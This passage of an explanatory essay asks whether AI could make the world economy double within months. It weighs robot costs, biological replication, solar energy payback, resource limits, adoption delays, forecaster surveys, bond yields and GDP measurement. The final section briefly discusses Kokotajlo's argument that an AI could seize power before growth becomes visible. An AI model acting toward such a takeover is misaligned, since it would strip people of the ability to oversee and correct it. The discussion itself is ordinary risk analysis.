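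### Robots that get cheaper

Binder's first three parts hold technology fixed. Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to get cheaper as factories build more of them, as has happened with many other products. If robots become twice as easy to make, the same factories can double the number of robots in half the time. Based on past cost declines in other industries, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots has to double one to five times before its growth rate doubles.

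If robots initially double once a year, we can calculate how long it would take before they doubled every three months.

| Doublings needed to double the growth rate | Time until robots double every three months | Robots by then, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 years | 4 times as many |
| 3 | 3.6 years | 64 times as many |
| 5 | 5.8 years | about 1,000 times as many |

In every case in this model, doubling within months comes after years of very rapid growth. The model also assumes an initial pace much faster than the recent one, since the world's last doubling of robots took six years. Epoch AI has estimated that established robot industries take 10 to 16 months to double their output, which is closer to the model's assumption.

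The cost data are a weak guide to such a fast expansion. They come from industries in which companies had years to study one generation of products before building the next, and there is little evidence on whether costs would fall as much with each doubling if doublings took only three months. In the data that Davidson and Hadshar use, energy industries needed two to ten doublings of production to halve their costs, so power plants might not keep up with robots. Construction also involves delays that lower costs don't shorten, such as waiting for concrete to harden.

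### What living things show

Davidson and Hadshar base their estimate for the third stage on how fast organisms multiply. Some bacteria double in hours. Fruit flies, which have brains and respond to their surroundings, can double their numbers in days, and rats in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that machines able to rebuild an economy might eventually double in days or weeks. One reader objected that organisms didn't evolve to multiply as fast as possible, so superintelligent engineers might design machines that double even faster.

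Bacteria are a misleading precedent for sustained growth because they run out of food almost at once. If a single bacterium could keep doubling every hour, its descendants would outweigh the Earth in less than six days. Laboratory doubling times are measured while someone else supplies everything the bacteria need.

The same is true of fruit flies, which eat sugar and yeast that plants and fungi have already made, whereas an automated economy has to produce its own materials and energy in mines, refineries and power stations. Each fruit fly takes about ten days to grow up, but the flies still multiply quickly because a female can lay hundreds of eggs. Similarly, if a factory takes six months to build, each existing factory would have to become 64 in that time for the number of factories to double every month.

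Algae and duckweed are better comparisons because they make their own food from sunlight, and they can still double within hours or days. But they only produce more of themselves. Binder points out that algae can't generate electricity, form large stable structures or transport energy over long distances. One proposal in reply to Davidson and Hadshar was to breed masses of small fly-like creatures and have them merge, through something like metamorphosis, into large biological robots, but nobody knows how to do this.

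*How Much for One Protein?* (2025) stresses that human inventions can't copy themselves, heal, feed themselves or fight off infections, and that even the simplest organism is far more complex than anything people can build. This is a good reason to doubt that engineers could soon copy biology, but it doesn't rule out the third stage, since organisms show that the laws of physics allow fast replication. Some readers thought a superintelligent AI might need only one laboratory and a few days to develop nanotechnology, which would make the slower stages unnecessary. There is no experiment or industrial record to support that estimate.

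Smaller machines are a less exotic way to go faster. An engineer who commented on the third part of Binder's series argued that many industrial processes run five times as fast if everything is a fifth of the size. Starting from a self-copying machine shop that doubled about once a year, he estimated that round-the-clock work, short-lived equipment and this reduction in size would cut the doubling time to about five weeks. The miniature economy could multiply first and build full-sized goods later. But he named ovens and electric motors as exceptions to the speedup, and another reader noted that different steps in construction scale in very different ways. His estimate therefore needs support from a working prototype, or at least a design for each important process.

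### Energy that pays for itself

An economy can't double faster than its energy supply unless it uses energy more efficiently. A solar panel adds to that supply only after it has generated as much energy as it took to make. This takes about a year for current panels and the equipment around them, so an economy that runs on today's solar technology can't double within months.

In a later study of the limits, Binder designed a solar power system to reproduce as fast as possible. Its panels are thin plastic films that robots unroll over the ground. Their light-absorbing layers are made of perovskites, crystals that companies don't yet produce at scale for this purpose. Each square metre of panel weighs about 100 grams and has to last only one year. At night, power comes from batteries that store energy by turning iron ore into iron. With a 1,000-kilometre transmission line, the system takes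 about ten days to generate as much energy as was used to make it.

That figure leaves out the factories. After adding the energy needed to build them and construction delays, Binder gets a doubling time of 16 days for the same system. The range is about ten days to a month, depending on the design and how long materials spend in transit.

This removes one objection to doubling within weeks, but it doesn't show that an economy could double that fast. Engineers have tested a key material in the batteries for only a few hundred hours, not a year, and nobody has built the whole system. Binder also expects robots, vehicles and chips to be harder to speed up than energy, because their supply chains are longer and more complicated. A power system that could double in two weeks would still grow slowly if the machines that install it took six months to double.

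### Sunlight, heat and materials

People use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, according to the Energy Institute's data for 2023. Sunlight above the atmosphere carries about 1,361 watts per square metre, according to NASA satellite measurements. Over the area of the Earth's disc, that comes to about 174,000 terawatts, or 8,700 times what people use. Energy use could therefore double thirteen times and still be less than the sunlight that the Earth receives.

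People could use only part of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Covering all land with panels like Binder's would supply about 6,000 terawatts, enough for energy use to double just over eight times. Energy use would reach that limit in just over eight years if it doubled every year, or in less than nine months if it doubled every month. Economic growth could continue for longer if people used energy more efficiently or got power from fusion or from space.

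Waste heat might matter earlier. Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, adding about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. A hundredfold increase in energy use, which takes fewer than seven doublings, would raise that to about 4 watts. This is roughly the same as the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, which climate scientists expect to warm the planet by about 3 °C in the long run. Solar power would add much less heat, because the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway, but nuclear and fossil power would add all of theirs. The oceans would delay the warming by decades, so waste heat limits how large the economy can safely become more than how fast it can grow.

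Metal shortages would slow growth only a little at first. As miners exhaust the best ore, they need more equipment to extract each tonne. Copper matters most, because nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use and doubling the capital stock would take about as much again. In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that mining copper would require 1.4 times as much equipment per tonne in an economy twice as large, and 3.3 times as much in one ten times as large. Even if copper and similar metals required ten times as much equipment per tonne, his estimated growth rate would fall only from 0.79 to 0.77, because mining them is a small part of the economy. Aluminium could also replace copper in most electrical equipment.

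Oil is scarcer. People have already extracted about half of what is recoverable, and Binder calculates that the rest could support an economy about twice the present size but not five times. A reader of *AI Industrial Takeoff*, another posting of the first part, objected that companies can make oil from coal or natural gas. Binder replied that his limit applies only to today's methods and that there are plenty of substitutes. But using them would slow growth. With solar panels and four hours of battery storage at prices projected for 2030, the maximum growth rate in his model falls from 0.79 to 0.45 a year and the doubling time rises from about 11 to 18 months, not counting construction delays.

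Shortages of iodine and caesium could also limit the fast-growing solar films. Their perovskite layers contain both elements, and building about 100 terawatts of capacity, little more than two doublings of present energy use, would exhaust the known reserves of each. Iodine can also be extracted from seawater at a higher price, but engineers would probably have to find a design that works without caesium.

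## Delays in adoption, and what forecasts and growth figures show

A machine that can do a job adds nothing to output until someone uses it. Firms have to reorganise around it, regulators may have to approve it, and investors have to pay for it before they know how large the demand will be. Like construction delays, these adoption delays matter more the faster output is supposed to grow.

### Why capable machines might stand idle

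In *The Great Inflection?* (2023), Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu debated whether growth would become explosive once AI could do most or all human tasks. Besiroglu, who co-wrote the earlier estimate of what an AI worker could cost, put the chance at 65%. Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, put it at 10% to 20%, with most of that probability on growth near the slow end of "explosive".

They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the average rate of the past century, or about 20% a year, for at least ten years. At 20%, output doubles in just under four years. A surge that doubled output in three months and then stopped wouldn't count, and doubling every three months for ten years would multiply output about a trillion times. So we can't infer from either man's odds how likely a doubling within months is.

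Clancy expects "a billion little bottlenecks", none of which would be decisive alone. Some are legal. Builders need planning permission and environmental assessments, drug companies need clinical trials, and people need a licence to work in medicine, law, accounting, plumbing or even cosmetology. Legislators could rewrite these rules for AI, but democracies do that slowly. Crops also take time to grow, and diseases take time to progress. Nobody has written down some jobs in detail, so an AI might have to learn them at the pace of an apprentice, because experience accumulates no faster than that. Some work also achieves little in total however well AI does it. For example, if two rival advertisers both get brilliant AI, their efforts may largely cancel out.

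Liability is another reason to wait. A hospital that lets an AI prescribe drugs has to know who pays for the AI's mistakes, and insurers usually set prices from past claims, which a new system doesn't have. Reorganising a firm can even lower its output at first, while staff learn new procedures and the old ones are still running.

Besiroglu replied that the enormous value of AI would give people strong incentives to remove or evade such restrictions. He doubted that governments could enforce them for long, because the cost of training a given AI system was falling by about 60% a year. At that rate, within ten years hobbyists could afford to train systems that only the largest companies could afford to train in 2023. He also raised the possibility that people whose labour nobody needs would lose political influence and the owners of AI would shape the rules.

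He suggested running slow experiments in parallel. Engineers could launch a hundred different rocket designs at once, instead of launching one, watching it explode and redesigning it. Better experiments and simulations could save further time.

Clancy found these replies speculative and noted that some of them assume AI has already become powerful enough to transform politics. The replies are also more convincing over years than over months. A fall in training costs that takes ten years can't overcome a regulation within months. Running experiments in parallel reduces the number of rounds needed, but each round still takes as long as before. If doctors have to follow patients for a year to learn whether a drug is safe, running a thousand trials at once won't give them the answer sooner.

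Even people who expect very powerful AI soon allow for such delays. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Patel in February 2026 that AI would spread extremely fast, "but not infinitely fast". He expects clinical trials to be much faster than they are today but still take time, and he adds another year or two for robotics.

In the same interview, he described a delay that comes from the AI companies themselves, which have to order computing power long before they know when customers will want it. If a company buys enough for a boom in 2027 and the boom arrives in 2028, it goes bankrupt. A prudent company therefore orders less than it would need if AI suddenly became far more useful, and if that happened, there would probably be too few chips to run the improved AI everywhere.

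Residents may also object to the data centres. The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026), an opinion article by an Oxford researcher, describes a growing revolt against them over noise, water use, energy prices and how few permanent jobs they bring. It also predicts a crash in AI investments, which would cut off money for new data centres. Companies can sometimes build elsewhere, but finding a new site and connecting it to the grid takes longer than a few months.

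### Separate bursts

A delay in adoption doesn't necessarily make growth slower once it starts. If every firm began to use AI exactly two years after it became capable, the boom would be just as sudden, but two years later. Growth becomes more gradual when some firms wait much longer than others.

Noah Smith argued on Noahpinion in November 2026 that technologies usually spread in this uneven way. A firm adopts a technology once it is useful enough to justify its cost, and the firm's productivity then rises very quickly for a short time. Smith cites research that found this pattern with electrification and with computer-controlled machines. He calls these bursts "little local Singularities" and doubts models in which steadily improving AI produces steadily faster growth.

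His argument allows for extremely fast growth in individual industries. Suppose an economy has 100 industries of equal size, and each doubles its output in a three-month burst when it adopts AI. If the bursts are spread evenly over 25 years, the whole economy grows by an average of 2.8% a year. If they are spread over five years, it grows by 15% a year. The economy doubles within three months only if every industry has its burst in the same three months.

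AI might bring the bursts closer together than electricity did. Besiroglu pointed out that earlier machines automated small parts of production and required expensive changes to everything around them, whereas an AI that can do whatever a person does could take over many tasks at once. A software company can also deliver a better model to all its customers on the same day. But a bank, a clinic and a building site differ in their equipment, legal obligations and wages, so adoption would probably not become profitable for all three in the same quarter.

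Rules that vary between industries spread out the bursts of growth, but a general ban that lasted five years and then ended could concentrate them by letting many industries adopt mature technology at the same time. In the debate, Besiroglu similarly argued that when some tasks resist automation, progress builds up elsewhere, and growth can surge once machines take over those tasks.

### Does competition remove the delays?

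Firms and countries gain an advantage by adopting a useful technology before others do. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that this makes prohibition futile, because a country that forbids an advance in automation only ensures that someone else gets it first. Smith partly agrees. He thinks frightened governments and AI companies could slow AI down but not stop it. Halving the pace of progress might move an intelligence explosion from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037.

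Competition between firms does least to speed adoption when the same rules bind all of them. A law firm can't win customers with an AI advocate if no court will hear it. Competition between countries could do more, since one permissive country could grow while the others hesitate. Suppose a country with 10% of world output doubles its output every three months while the rest of the world doesn't grow. World output doubles after about ten months, and doubles again within the next five. If the country starts with only 1%, the first doubling takes 20 months.

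World output could in principle double within a year even if most governments refused to take part. But this would require a country with few restrictions and an already large economy that could expand its own supply of chips, energy and materials just as fast. Most countries would have to change their laws first, and a government that took six months to do so would miss two doublings.

The argument that competition will force firms to adopt AI is convincing over a decade but doubtful over a few months. Firms have always had reasons to adopt useful machines before their rivals, yet electricity took decades to transform factories.

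Deliberate slowing can also have a much larger effect during a boom than before it. A slowdown before a boom delays its start. If governments or laboratories halve the pace of growth once the boom is under way, an economy that was doubling every three months would take six months to double.

### What forecasters expect

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked several groups to forecast the US economy under different assumptions about AI. They ran the survey between October 2025 and February 2026, and a typical participant spent about eight hours on it. The final sample included 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 "superforecasters" with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and 401 members of the public.

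Participants considered three scenarios for what AI could do by 2030. In the slow one, AI handles half of the freelance programming jobs that take an expert a day. In the moderate one, it handles nearly all of those that take an expert five days. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, completes years of research in months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. An ability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do today. On average, the economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance.

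The table shows how fast participants thought the US economy would grow in 2045–2049 if the rapid scenario came true. The upper forecast is the rate that a typical participant thought growth had a 10% chance of exceeding.

| Group | Median forecast | Upper forecast | Doubling time at the upper forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.5% | 7.0% | 10 years |
| AI experts | 5.3% | 9.3% | 8 years |
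| Superforecasters | 4.0% | 7.0% | 10 years |
| General public | 4.5% | 7.1% | 10 years |

For 2025–2029, the medians in the rapid scenario were between 3.3% and 3.7%. With no scenario assumed, the economists expected 2.5% in both periods.

The economists most often explained such modest growth by saying that new technologies take a long time to spread. They noted that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to have a measurable effect on productivity. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same survey, reports that several doubted a rich country could sustain double-digit growth because none ever has.

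Slow adoption can easily explain the forecasts for 2025–2029, since AI reaches the rapid scenario's abilities only by 2030, but it explains the later forecasts less well. By 2045, machines that outperform people at most mental and physical work would have existed for 15 years, and businesses would have had strong reasons to use them. Economists who still expect growth of 3.5% must believe in more lasting obstacles or trust history more than the growth models covered earlier.

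Differences of this kind account for most of the disagreement. According to a thread about the survey quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), differences between the scenarios explain only 5.2% of the variance, so people who agree about what AI will be able to do can still disagree widely about its economic effects.

Only about 3% of the nearly 4,900 experts Karger and colleagues contacted completed the survey. Adjusting the economists' results for experience and location changed them little. When the researchers combined everyone's probabilities into one distribution, they capped growth at 10% a year, although some AI experts had forecast far more. The combined results therefore don't show how many participants took a doubling within a year seriously, but the medians show that most did not expect one.

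Other published forecasts cover a much wider range. At the low end, Karger and colleagues report that the economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, because most of the tasks current AI can affect have low value or are hard to automate reliably. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) gives 1.25% over ten years as the midpoint of his estimates for the total gain in GDP. Gains at that rate would shorten the doubling time of an economy otherwise growing by 2% a year from 35 years to 33.

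Amodei told Patel he expects growth of 10% to 20% a year, while OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* gives his forecast as 10% to 15%. At those rates the economy would double every four to seven years. He rejected growth of 300% a year, which would double the economy every six months. He also worried that Silicon Valley might grow by 50% a year while growth in most other places hardly sped up.

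Acemoglu and Amodei disagree less directly than it appears from their numbers, because Acemoglu's estimate is for realistic near-term adoption of AI, while Amodei's is for AI systems that together amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center".

His company's economists reached a similar figure. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* (2026) describes three scenarios for the United States, in which AI makes the economy 1.6%, 8.3% or 32.4% larger in 2030 than it would otherwise be. In the most extreme scenario, growth reaches 15% a year, enough to double output in about five years. This scenario would probably require self-improving AI and rapid adoption in office work. The model leaves out highly capable robots, and more than one outside reviewer thought it might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. Other reviewers thought the extreme scenario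 was better read as a thought experiment.

OODA Loop also quotes two bolder forecasts. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that growth could reach 30% a year or more. At 30%, the economy would double in 2.6 years. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s. OODA Loop takes this to mean growth of 100% a year, although the phrase doesn't give a length for each doubling. Even on that reading, the fastest doubling in these forecasts would take a year, four times as long as three months.

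### What interest rates imply

Long-term bond prices also reflect what investors expect. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue that interest rates after inflation would be high if markets expected AI to transform the world soon. People would have less reason to save if they expected AI to make them rich or kill them, so loans would be scarcer and more expensive.

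The saving formula from the discussion of machine labour implies that savers who were certain of 30% growth would demand a return of about 33% a year, if impatience is 3% and *η* is 1. Long-term inflation-protected government bonds have had yields in the low single digits in recent years, so investors do not regard such growth as certain.

But low yields are compatible with a substantial chance of such a transformation. Suppose investors think there is a 10% chance that they will be a thousand times richer before a 30-year bond matures. The repayment would then be almost worthless to them, so they pay about 10% less for the bond today. Spread over 30 years, this raises the yield by only about 0.35 percentage points. A 50% chance would raise it by 2.3 points. These figures are nearly the same whether the thousandfold rise takes ten months or ten years, as long as it happens before the bond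 matures. Low yields are therefore evidence against confidence in a transformation, but they can't be used to tell whether it would take months or years.

The inference has other weaknesses:

- Investors may not have thought seriously about AI, and traders who have may be unable to hold a losing bet for twenty years until they turn out to be right.
- People who fear that AI will destroy their wages might save more, to own some of the capital that replaces them. That would push interest rates down.
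- Governments and data-centre builders also borrow heavily, so a rise in interest rates wouldn't show that markets had come to expect explosive growth.

### Growth so far

The US economy grew by an average of 2.4% a year in 2021–2025, according to the baseline Karger and colleagues gave their participants. Total factor productivity grew by about 1% a year, and neither figure is unusual. In July 2026, Smith wrote on Noahpinion that productivity growth was fairly robust but "nothing really amazing", and that AI had not significantly disrupted employment, even though it was already solving famous problems in mathematics.

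Falling employment among young workers may be an early sign of change. Karger and colleagues cite a study that found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. A Danish study found a similar decline, but the decline was no larger at firms that had adopted AI, so something else may have caused it.

Smith discusses two possible explanations for why such capable AI has changed so little. One is that regulation and other frictions hold it back, in which case much of the gain may still come. The other is that intelligence itself has diminishing returns. The AI researcher François Chollet compares improving intelligence to making a ball rounder, which changes little once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who are sceptical of many claims about AI, predict that it will never be much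 better than trained people at forecasting elections, because chance plays too large a part in the result. Smith thinks that even if intelligence has diminishing returns, AI could raise productivity enormously, since owners can build more data centres and run more copies.

These figures are good evidence against the claim that the AI of 2025 was enough to produce explosive growth. They are much weaker evidence about AI that outperforms people at nearly everything, because nobody has built it yet. AI output can also triple every year for a couple of years with little effect on total output, as in Christiano's example.

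Official statistics would also give poor warning of a boom that lasted only months. The United States publishes its first estimate of quarterly GDP about a month after the quarter ends. If output began to double every three months on 1 January, the first estimate for that quarter would appear at the end of April, when the economy would already be about two and a half times as large as it was on 1 January.

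### What GDP leaves out

A large change in what people can do might also not show up in GDP. Statisticians weight each product by how much people spend on it, so a product that becomes almost free soon counts for almost nothing. Clancy expects this to happen in the industries that AI transforms most, unless people want vastly more of what those industries produce.

Suppose the output of digital services rises a thousandfold within a year while everything else stays the same, and their share of spending falls from 10% to 1%. Total output rises about 100-fold if measured at the old prices, but only 1% at the new ones. American statisticians take a geometric average of two such figures, which would make the increase about tenfold. If they updated the prices continuously as digital services got cheaper, they might find growth of only about 30%. Depending on how often prices are updated, the same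 event could count as more than three doublings of the economy or less than half of one.

The economist Phil Trammell had this kind of problem in mind when he told Epoch AI that "real GDP is not a quantity". New products make the problem worse. If AI discovered a cure for dementia, statisticians would have no earlier price to compare with. They would record what patients paid for the cure, and any later fall in its price, but not how much better off people were for being able to buy it.

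GDP can also exaggerate the effect of AI. A new data centre counts as investment when a company builds it, whether or not the AI it runs proves useful. A construction boom could therefore raise growth for a few years before anyone knew whether AI had made the rest of the economy more productive.

### Events that could come before growth

Daniel Kokotajlo argues that the most important effects of AI might come before any visible rise in world output. He is concerned with the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. More capable AI would lead to both this point and faster growth, but the two might require different capabilities and take different amounts of time. An AI that could seize power would not have to wait for factories to reorganise or for regulators to license it.

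Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, but world output still seemed to follow its ancient trend. Growth picked up strongly only around 1850. He warns against relying much on the analogy, and he accepts that the point of no return might come after growth speeds up, or at the same time.

The argument means that ordinary growth figures would not be enough to show that AI had changed little of importance, though it doesn't make a doubling within months any more likely. Christiano, who proposed world output as the test of a takeoff, still expects growth to speed up first. He argues that companies can release AI products much faster than they could release earlier technologies, so each generation of AI would have months or years to affect the economy before a much better one arrived.
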